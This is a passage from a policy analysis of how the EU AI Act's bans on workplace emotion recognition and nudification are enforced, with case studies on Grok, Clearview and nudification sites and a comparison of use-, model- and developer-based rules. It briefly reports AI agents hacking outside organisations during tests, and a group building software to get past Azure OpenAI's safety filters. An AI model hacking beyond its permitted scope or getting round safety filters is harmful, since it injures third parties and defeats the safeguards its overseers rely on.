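A developer could see more of the finished application by monitoring deployers more closely, but the law discourages this. The European Commission wants providers to act on known misuse, but their checks must not become "general monitoring" of what deployers do and must comply with other EU law.

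The Commission does not define general monitoring, but the term is familiar from EU internet law. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled that a national court could not order an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), the Court allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove posts equivalent to one already found unlawful, as long as automated tools could find them without an independent assessment of each. Both cases concern orders against internet companies, so they apply to AI developers only by analogy.

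On that analogy, a filter that checks generated pictures for nudity is fairly safe, since it looks for one kind of content. A programme that tries to work out what every business customer does with a speech model looks much more like general monitoring. An automated search for prompts that ask for an employee's mood falls somewhere between the two. The words alone don't show whether an exception applies, so the developer would still have to make the kind of assessment that the Court did not want to impose on Facebook.

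Data protection law also limits what a developer can look at. A developer usually handles a business customer's recordings as a "processor", which acts on the customer's instructions. If it uses the recordings to investigate the customer, it is acting for its own purposes and needs its own legal basis. The people recorded also include the employees whom the ban protects, and they might not want another company's staff listening to their calls.

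Recent research suggests how a developer could learn what its model is used for without people reading conversations. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people use Microsoft's Bing Copilot, automatic filters removed phone numbers, email addresses and similar details before the researchers received the data. Language models then classified the conversations, and the researchers worked only with the labels and measurements. They published only figures that covered more than 200 users.

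Removing names and numbers does not make a conversation anonymous, because unusual wording can identify the person who wrote it. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* concludes that companies should collect less data and restrict access to it, rather than rely only on deleting obvious identifiers. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) uses ChatGPT histories donated by volunteers to study what AI systems can infer about people after their personal details are removed.

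The privacy protection in the Copilot study also limits its use for enforcement. From a statistic about more than 200 people, a developer could learn that emotion scoring of staff is common, but not which company is doing it. To act on a breach, the developer has to link the result to an account. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers described Clio, a system that automatically groups similar conversations. The company used it to find a network of accounts producing spam, which broke its rules as a pattern even though no single conversation did.

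A developer could apply the same idea to speech. Software would flag accounts that repeatedly ask the model to infer the moods of telephone staff from recordings, and the developer would then ask those customers what the analysis is for, as a thorough sign-up check would have done. Nobody would have to listen to a call, and a lawful customer could answer in a sentence. An evasive answer would give the developer a specific reason to investigate, which is easier to defend than watching everyone.

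## What enforcement has achieved so far

The sceptic's last premise is that authorities cannot reach the companies that build and use banned applications. To reach them, an authority has to learn of the practice, prove who is responsible, get hold of that company or person, and impose a penalty that makes them stop. The AI Act's record is too short to show how well this works, but authorities have pursued similar practices under older laws for years.

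### Who enforces Article 5

National market surveillance authorities, chosen by each member state, enforce the prohibitions against most companies. Denmark was the first member state to pass implementing legislation, in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation* (2025). The Danish digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, enforces the bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities, social scoring, face scraping and emotion recognition, according to its guidance, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. The Danish data protection authority enforces the bans on crime prediction and biometric categorisation.

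Article 75, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for two kinds of AI system. The first is a system, such as ChatGPT, built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or corporate group. The second is a system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Exceptions include systems that police forces or banks provide. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

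The AI Office supervises the providers of these systems, but it supervises a deployer only if the deployer belongs to the same group as the provider. Two authorities may therefore have to deal with a single breach.

| How the employer gets its anger scores | Who supervises the supplier | Who supervises the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a tool from an integrator | National authority | National authority |
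| Uploads calls to a chatbot whose maker built the model | AI Office | National authority |
| Has a coding agent build the tool | The employer is the supplier | National authority |

A national authority that suspects the chatbot's maker of a violation can ask the AI Office to act, giving its facts and reasons. The AI Office must reply within four months. The independent integrator is outside the AI Office's remit unless its product becomes part of a very large platform.

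### How an authority finds out what happened

The EU's general law on product inspections, which also covers AI systems, lets national officials demand documents, inspect premises without notice and buy products under a false identity. For example, an official could pose as a call-centre manager, ask the integrator for a demonstration and see the anger chart.

It is harder for a national authority to get information about the underlying model. Article 75(3), in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, lets an authority turn to the AI Office if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about another company's model. The AI Office then enforces access and must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. A banned emotion-recognition tool is not high-risk under the Act, because the high-risk list includes emotion recognition only where the law permits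 it. An authority investigating an illegal anger chart therefore has a weaker route to the developer than one investigating a lawful version of the same product.

This looks like an oversight, and it probably matters less than it seems. The evidence that a tool scores employees is in the integrator's prompts, the employer's dashboard and the staff records, and the authority can demand all of these directly. The developer's record of the integrator's requests would help if the integrator had deleted its own copy. But that record is information about a customer rather than the model, so Article 75(3) might not cover it even in a high-risk case.

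The AI Office has stronger powers over the companies it supervises. It can order them to give it access to their systems, explain how they work and preserve documents. It can inspect their offices, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. If a company resists, the Office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can also close a case by making a company's promises legally binding, and reopen it if the company breaks them.

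### How large the fines can be

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. A model developer that neglects its own duties, such as informing integrators, faces a maximum of €15 million or 3%, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Act's wording suggests that Article 5 doesn't cover a company that supplies only a model. If so, the company faces only the lower maximum, even when its model powers a banned tool.

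For small companies, the Act caps fines at the lower of the two figures instead. An integrator with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, which it might earn back in a few months if it sells anger charts to fifty employers. An order to take the product off the market would hurt it more. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* notes that national authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days.

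The European Commission says that individuals and organisations can enforce the two newest bans in court without waiting for an authority to act.

### The record to December 2026

The first eight prohibitions applied from February 2025, and fines for breaking them became possible that August. A year after the prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any action under them. This is partly because the Act's chapter on inspections and investigations did not apply until 2 August 2026. Many countries were also late to name their national contact points. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, counted eight of the 27 on the Commission's list in March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

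The AI Office and the national authorities began full enforcement on 2 August. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes an online tool for complaints about the systems the AI Office supervises and another for whistleblowers who work with providers. Integrators also have a channel for reporting model developers. The Commission mentions no equivalent channel for developers to report what integrators have built.

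The AI Office is short of staff. It had 145 employees in July, 34 of them in its regulation and compliance team, and the Commission had asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. That focus is reasonable for the risks that worry her, such as cyberattacks, but it would leave little time for a chatbot that scores employees' voices. According to Wilson Sonsini, the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail.

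The office also faces American pressure. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

Anonymous websites report AI Act fines that no authority has announced. Leaving those out, the public record since August is short:

- In September, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced that the Danish agency had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, in industries that included telemarketing.
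- In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. This concerns the safety of the developers' own systems, and no customer had put them to a banned use.
- On 2 December, the day the nudification ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. It did so under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

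No authority seems to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December 2026, so any company deterred so far has been deterred by the text of the law rather than by seeing another company fined. The absence of fines does not confirm the sceptic's premise, because authorities had been using their full powers for only four months.

The Danish inspections come closest to the call-centre example, since telemarketing firms run call centres and the agency enforces the ban on reading employees' emotions. But the agency also enforces the ban on manipulation, an obvious concern with firms that sell by telephone, so the inspections may have been about that instead. It isn't clear whether they led to any sanction.

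### A bank that analysed its calls

In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) for using a real version of the call-centre tool. The bank ran AI software on recordings of its customer service calls to find keywords and estimate the speakers' emotional state. It used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back, and it also wanted to make its call-centre staff more efficient. The authority found that the bank had not properly informed its customers and had no valid legal basis for the analysis.

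Today, scoring the customers would be high-risk and scoring the staff would be banned, so the case matches Article 5 only in part. But the responsible company was easy to find. A bank has a licence, an address and records, and it cannot leave the country to avoid a fine. The employer in the call-centre example is in much the same position, and will find it hard to deny responsibility or escape once an authority knows about the tool.

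The case also shows that laws other than use-based prohibitions can constrain such a use. The Hungarian authority could act under data protection law three years before Article 5 applied, and it did not need to settle who had built the software.

### Grok: one group supplies the model, the chatbot and the platform

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that they could reply to someone's photograph and have the chatbot Grok digitally undress the person in it and post the result publicly. Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X at the time. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, ordinary photographs posted online were enough, and the victims included private women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors.

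The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the 23,000 figure as a minimum number of child abuse images, but it is an extrapolation from the sample. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, this would be one of the largest known cases of its kind.

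On 7 January, Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still making sexualised deepfakes despite the threat of legal action. Two days later X limited the feature on its platform to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister's office called insulting to victims. On 14 January X said that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. But in tests that Reuters published in early February, Grok still produced sexualised images in 45 of the first 55 attempts. The reporters had uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues and told Grok that the people shown had not consented.

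Authorities in many countries responded within weeks.

| Authority | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Commission | Ordered X on 8 January to preserve documents about Grok, and opened a DSA investigation on 26 January |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks, after X promised safeguards |
| Ofcom, the British online safety regulator | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January |
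| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January |
| Paris prosecutors | Searched X's French offices on 3 February and summoned Musk for questioning |
| British and Irish data protection authorities | Opened inquiries in February |
| A court in Amsterdam | Ordered xAI in March to stop Grok undressing people in the Netherlands, or pay €100,000 a day |

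The first three steps of enforcement were easy in this case. The images were public, so nobody had to discover them. One group of companies had made the model, put it into a chatbot and run the platform that spread the results, so there was no separate integrator to blame. X has millions of European users and an Irish subsidiary that answers to EU regulators.

Penalties have been much slower to take effect. The new ban on such systems did not exist in January, so the Commission had to use the DSA, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. In one, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as low risk. According to press reports, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

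The investigation began to take shape eleven months ago and is still open. The Commission's earlier case against X suggests this pace is normal. It opened that case in December 2023 and fined X €120 million two years later for breaking transparency rules, in a matter unrelated to Grok. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July. Musk is still trying to overturn the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has said it will join the case on his side.

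X changed Grok long before any regulator could have fined it. Advertisers, governments and the press were all objecting at the time, so no single cause stands out. The blocks in Asia were the fastest official measure, and a government can impose one without proving a case in court. But a block also cuts off everyone who uses the chatbot lawfully, so it is a poor way to enforce a ban on one use.

Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new prohibition when it could have enforced its existing rules more strictly. She is right that the DSA already required X to deal with Grok, but the DSA's risk rules apply only to very large platforms and search engines. They do not directly cover a small website that undresses people, or a chatbot that runs outside any such platform, whereas Article 5 does. If the same thing happened now, the AI Office would also be responsible for Grok under either limb of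 Article 75, so there would at least be no argument about which authority should act.

### Clearview AI: large fines that nobody collects

Clearview AI, an American company, has collected tens of billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition service that it sells mainly to police. Like xAI, it makes both the model and the application, although its model has only one purpose. European data protection authorities have been taking action against it since before the AI Act existed, and no company is a better test of whether they can enforce the law against a firm with no office in Europe.

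| Authority | Sum | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million | 2022 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million | 2022 |
| France | €20 million, plus €5.2 million for ignoring the order | 2022 and 2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | 2024 |

Clearview does not seem to have paid any of this. It argues that it has no premises or customers in the EU and that European data protection law doesn't apply to it. It appealed in Britain, where a tribunal overturned the fine in 2023. A higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the British regulator did have jurisdiction and sent the case back. Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision. EU authorities cannot collect a fine in New York themselves, and American courts are generally unwilling to enforce another country's penalties.

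The Dutch authority has since looked into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. A criminal case could restrict where the managers travel, which might worry them more than fines that regulators can't collect.

The authorities did better with Clearview's customers. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, in 2021 because officers had used the service without authorisation. The Dutch authority warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview could expect heavy fines. Clearview says it no longer has EU customers, so this approach may have worked, even though the company still has Europeans' faces in its database.

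American plaintiffs got further with Clearview itself. In 2022 the company settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union, under an Illinois law on biometric data, and agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States. In 2025 a judge approved a separate settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million, because Clearview could not afford to pay them in cash. Clearview took these cases seriously because it could lose its American business.

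Article 5's ban on face scraping may add little against Clearview. The Act probably does not cover a company that scrapes European faces to serve only American police forces and has no sales or output in the EU. Data protection law, however, can cover a foreign company that monitors people in Europe.

### Nudification sites: independent integrators that hide

Most nudification services are built by an independent integrator, so they fit the supply chain described in the sceptical argument more closely than Grok or Clearview do. Graphika, a social network analysis company, counted 34 such services with 24 million visitors in September 2023. It attributed their growth largely to open-source image models, which spared operators from developing their own. The 85 sites that Indicator studied in 2025 together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month, and Indicator estimated that they might earn up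 to $36 million a year.

These services are easy to find because they have to advertise, but it is hard to find out who runs them and where. In October 2025, a New Jersey teenager sued the operator of ClothOff, one of the best-known apps, with help from a legal clinic at Yale. The clinic's lawyers said that the company was registered in the British Virgin Islands and that they believed its operators were in Belarus. They then struggled to deliver the court papers. That same month, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, but if an operator ignores such an order, it does little except provide a basis for blocking the site.

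Operators with an identifiable company behind them have been easier to stop. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 nudification sites that had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked Californians, and one owner, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000. In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudification site, £50,000 for failing to check its visitors' ages, and the site blocked British users. The same month, Australia's eSafety Commissioner said a British company behind several popular nudification services had withdrawn from the country after an official warning.

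These sums are small compared with the industry's income, and blocking a service in one country leaves it running everywhere else. The British and Australian cases still protected people in the regulator's country to some extent, which is all a national ban can be expected to do. A determined user can get around a country block, but many users are schoolchildren who found these services through an advertisement.

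### Pressure on hosts, app stores and payment firms

Since the operators are hard to find, some authorities and companies have turned to the businesses the operators depend on. These businesses are usually large, easy to identify and protective of their reputations.

Losing a service provider can quickly shut down a site. Mr. Deepfakes, the largest website for sharing deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025 after a "critical service provider" withdrew. The same month, Civitai, which hosted most of the model variants imitating real people that *Deepfakes on Demand* covered, banned models and images of real people under pressure from payment companies. Its card processor dropped it anyway. Civitai's terms had existed for years, but it removed the models because of the threat to its income.

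In the Australian case, the model host Hugging Face also changed its terms after talks with eSafety, and now requires people who publish models there to take steps against misuse. The new terms do not recall copies that people have already downloaded.

App stores matter because many users never visit a nudification website. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found about a hundred apps in the Apple and Google stores that could digitally undress people, which together had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Many were general tools for editing photographs or swapping faces, so most downloads probably had nothing to do with nudity. Apple and Google removed dozens of the apps after the group contacted them. On 2 December the Commission questioned both companies about the same weakness, and under the DSA it can fine them up to 6% of turnover if their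 safeguards are inadequate.

Suppliers sometimes sue as well. In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline, the Hong Kong company behind an app called CrushAI, for repeatedly getting nudification ads past Meta's reviewers. Microsoft's case is more relevant to general-purpose models because it involved a hosted one. In late 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had stolen customers' credentials for its Azure OpenAI service, built software to get past the safety filters and sold access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. A court let Microsoft seize the group's website, and the company then named suspected members in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The hosted model left enough traces for Microsoft to identify people who were trying to hide. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, Microsoft would have had no stolen credentials to trace and no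 grounds to sue.

Pressure on intermediaries has two weaknesses. Operators can move to less careful hosts or take cryptocurrency, so the service becomes harder to use but stays available. Payment companies can also drop a customer without proving that the customer broke the law or offering an appeal, so lawful services can lose their income too. Civitai also tightened its rules on other sexual content while it was trying to keep its card processor.

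### What an ordinary integrator risks

The call-centre integrator would be easier to catch than the nudification cases suggest. ClothOff's operators can sell to anonymous teenagers from abroad, but few employers would buy staff monitoring from a company with no address. A company that sells software to employers also has to send salespeople, sign contracts, issue invoices and connect its product to the customer's telephone system.

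If the integrator is in another EU country, the authorities there can act against it. If it is outside the EU, it might ignore a fine, as Clearview has done, but the employers that are its customers could not. The authority could fine them, as Sweden did with its police, and the integrator would lose its European market.

The tool is still hard to detect mainly because only managers see the dashboard. An authority might never hear of the anger chart unless an employee complains, and employees may not know that the software is scoring them. The Danish agency's decision to inspect an industry without waiting for a scandal is therefore a better model for enforcing this prohibition than relying on complaints. An inspector who finds one integrator can also demand its customer list, which may lead to dozens of employers at once. Customer lists won't reveal an employer that had a coding agent build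 the tool.

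## Whether rules should attach to uses, models or developers

Finding an employer that had a coding agent build its anger chart is difficult, which is an argument for attaching the law to something easier to find than a use, such as a model or the company that trained it. Many companies, investors and scholars disagree and think the law should target uses.

Lawmakers have four main options, and each would bind different people. The table shows how they would apply to the call-centre tool and to a typical nudification site, whose operator has fine-tuned an open-weight image model and runs it on rented machines.

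| The rule attaches to | Whom it binds over the call-centre tool | Whom it binds over the nudification site |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | The integrator and the employer | The operator, and users who mean to make such images |
| Models above a threshold of computing power | Nobody | Usually nobody |
| Developers above a threshold of size | Nobody | Nobody |
| Integrators who modify a model | Nobody, because a prompt does not change the model | The operator |

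### Uses

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model usually lacks the information to distinguish misuse from ordinary use, because the person misusing it can withhold the context. The harmful part of a phishing email, for example, is the linked web page, which the model isn't given, so the only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. They compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". They wanted most defences to be placed where the harm happens. Email scanners, for instance, catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it.

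This describes the call-centre tool well, since the facts that make it illegal are outside the model.

Nudification fits Narayanan and Kapoor's rule less neatly. They first listed intimate images as an exception, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. They still thought it worthwhile for a model to refuse to generate any nudes, because that burdens legitimate users far less than refusing to write emails.

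Their main premise has weakened since 2024 because models now receive more of the context. If a manager asks a coding agent for an anger chart, the agent could refuse, unless the manager hides the purpose by dividing the work between several tools.

The political version of the argument goes further. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI companies, wants governments to punish people who use AI to break the law and not to regulate AI development. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, or from penalising developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. The law firm Proskauer calls this something like a liability shield and compares it with Section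 230, the American law that prevents courts from treating online platforms as the publishers of their users' posts.

Another of the White House's recommendations would also weaken use-based bans, by barring states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. A supervisor may lawfully listen to calls and note who sounds angry, so if a state copied the EU's ban on emotion recognition, a court might well find that it unduly burdened the use of AI for the same task. California's law on companies that keep serving a nudification site after notice could also be open to challenge if a prosecutor applied it to a model developer, unless it counted as one of the general laws that states may keep.

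Narayanan and Kapoor would place more responsibility on developers. They suggested that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also thought that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones, but saw no legal tool to enforce it.

The main objection to regulating only uses is that it gives the developer, the company that knows most about the model, little reason to prevent harm. In a model bill on product liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that only the developer has access to the training data, test results and controls that determine whether a model is safe. Developers then use contracts to shift liability to integrators and deployers, who have little ability to test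 the model.

Defenders of use-based rules reply that developers can't price or prevent harms they can't foresee, and would respond to open-ended liability by restricting lawful customers. This reply is weak for image editors, whose makers can foresee nudification and filter it cheaply, but stronger for speech models, whose makers have no comparable filter to add.

Several bills in Congress reject the White House's approach. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would make a developer liable for a system that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", according to the text on congress.wiki. A bill summarized by Senator Blackburn's office would let the federal government, the states and private parties sue developers over defective design. It would also make deployers liable if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse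 it.

Two proposals from autumn 2026 concern harm that AI agents cause. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators to face criminal and civil liability when agents hack (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Neither proposal seems to have become law. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are preparing further bills on company liability (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

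Bills that base liability on product defects would help the two groups of victims unequally. If someone used an unfiltered image tool to make a fake nude of a woman, she could argue that the missing filter is a design defect, but a call-centre employee may have no defect to point to.

### Models

The case for regulating models is that some dangers arise before anyone puts the model to use, and some harms are too severe to deal with afterwards. The AI agents that the EU began to investigate in October had hacked outside organisations during tests, though no customer had given them a banned purpose. A thief could also steal a model before its release. A use-based ban would not prevent such hacking or theft.

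Wang and colleagues, who generally prefer to regulate applications, accept part of this case. They compare catastrophic risks from AI with nuclear accidents, which governments try to prevent through detailed rules on materials and plants. They would allow rules on a technology itself if three conditions hold:

- rules on uses are impractical;
- the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology;
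- the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can add smaller models, for example because thousands of businesses use them. Developers of these models must reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and test them, including against deliberate attack.

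The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply. Signatories write a safety framework that defines in advance the levels of risk they would accept. They test each model against those levels, add safeguards, decide whether to release it, and report their reasoning to the AI Office.

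Four risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The last overlaps with Article 5, but the two rules cover different things. Under the Code, harmful manipulation means the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A developer has to test whether its model could do this, even if nobody has tried to use it that way.

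The wellbeing chatbot that pushes a few vulnerable users into dangerous exercise would probably not meet that description, because it does not act strategically or target a large population. Article 5 can still cover it, since a handful of serious injuries is enough. Conversely, a model that could talk millions of voters out of their beliefs would concern a signatory of the Code long before it breached Article 5.

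The Code has weaker requirements for intimate images than for its four specified systemic risks. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and an appendix mentions non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material among the examples to consider. The developer judges whether these risks are systemic for its own model. It could argue that they are not, because the Act's definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and less advanced models can also undress people in images.

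The first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia's A100 chips. An A100 performs at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the training used under 2 × 10²³ operations, less than a fiftieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Commission's guidance for model developers sets a much lower figure, 10²³, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Chips run below their peak speed in practice, so Stable Diffusion probably fell short of that figure too.

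Critics of compute thresholds more often complain that the thresholds go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Rules that name a technique also encourage people to switch to another. Wang and colleagues give the example of the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which covered one method of altering DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry equal or greater risks.

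Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that computing power should serve only as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. This is reasonable for catastrophic risks, because the most dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the largest models. It doesn't help with nudification or emotion recognition, which need no frontier ability. A threshold low enough to include every image editor and speech model would also include thousands of harmless models.

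A rule about models need not be based on computing power, however. Wang and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require image generators to have filters against intimate images of real people, because the harm is well documented, immediate and easy to inflict at scale. They accept that people have so far got around such filters. Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) similarly argued that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

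### Developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan instead propose regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced AI. Regulators would identify these companies by something like their yearly spending on AI research. The most serious risks a company poses may come from how it works, including how well it guards its models and how it uses them internally before release. These risks aren't tied to any one model, and they remain when a company trains a smaller model that performs as well as its predecessor. A spending threshold would also exempt small firms.

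Rules for developers can coexist with use-based rules. A draft statute by Ball would set national rules for developers and preserve the states' authority over "uses and deployments", along with consumer, civil rights and criminal law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates companies but uses a model threshold to determine which ones it covers. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and report to the state on risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the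 same revenue threshold and a 72-hour reporting deadline.

Federal proposals are moving in this direction. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* traces the audit requirement to a similar law in Illinois. Grande (2026) reports in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* that the draft would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care and a power to block unsafe releases, both limited to catastrophic risks and the most capable models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington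 block unsafe models* (2026).

These laws would not protect a call-centre employee. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Even a thousand charts of employees' anger would fall far short of that threshold, as would a nudification site, which harms its victims one at a time. Supporters can fairly reply that the laws were written for other dangers.

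A law with a size threshold can still impose duties about ordinary harms, though. The EU's Digital Services Act works similarly, since its risk rules apply to any very large platform, whatever its purpose. A comparable AI law could require large developers to take complaints about customers, keep records long enough to investigate them, and act on what they find. That would help the employee whose employer uses a large developer's hosted model, provided that somebody complains. It wouldn't affect the nudification operator, who has no account for a large developer to close.

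### Integrators who modify models

Anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a foundation model can add a dangerous ability or remove a safeguard, so rules that bind only the original developer may achieve little. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), by Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, calls anyone who makes such changes a "downstream developer" and gives examples of the resulting harms that range from intimate image abuse to bioterrorism.

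Nudification is the clearest case for regulating those who modify models, because a site's operator may have restored an ability that the original developer deliberately left out.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung acknowledge the main objection to regulating modifiers directly, which is that modifiers are numerous, varied and quickly growing in number, so rules could be hard to enforce and could burden many harmless projects. For example, there are tens of thousands of image-model variants that imitate real people. They therefore expect that lawmakers will have to require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, for instance by restricting which changes customers can make. They would add rules for modifiers where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They also discuss gentler tools, such as voluntary guidance and clarifying how ordinary negligence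 law applies.

A developer that hosts its model can restrict fine-tuning, but one that publishes the weights gives up most of that control. The Future of Life Institute would address this through liability. Another of its model bills would make a developer that releases a frontier model's weights liable, for five years, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later version, and victims would not have to prove a defect. Few open-weight developers could insure against that liability, and this may be part of the bill's purpose. The bill would still not cover nudification.

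Proving who caused a harm is difficult too. In American product liability law, the supplier of a component is generally responsible only if the component was defective, if integration made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in the integration. Wang and colleagues point out that this rule depends on courts being able to tell the component from the finished product. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a court would have to work out which company caused which behaviour.

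A rule about modifying models would not cover the call-centre tool, because the integrator writes a prompt and connects a dashboard without changing the model. Lawmakers could extend the rule to everyone who builds a product on a model, but that would recreate the AI Act's category of system "provider". They would still need to decide which products to forbid, which in this example means banning the use.

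### Whether the EU's two sets of rules meet

The EU regulates both uses and models. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar split among safety specialists. Traditional safety engineers work "downstream" and judge whether a self-driving car is safe for the roads, speed limits and weather it will encounter. Researchers on advanced models work "upstream" and ask whether a model could escape human control or explain how to make a bomb, regardless of where it is used.

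The AI Act's original design sorted systems by intended use, and lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Agents*.

A company that builds a very large model and runs its own chatbot on it must meet the systemic-risk duties for the model and keep the chatbot from breaching Article 5. The AI Office supervises compliance with both duties. The company's tests for harmful manipulation under the Code could also reveal whether the chatbot manipulates individual users.

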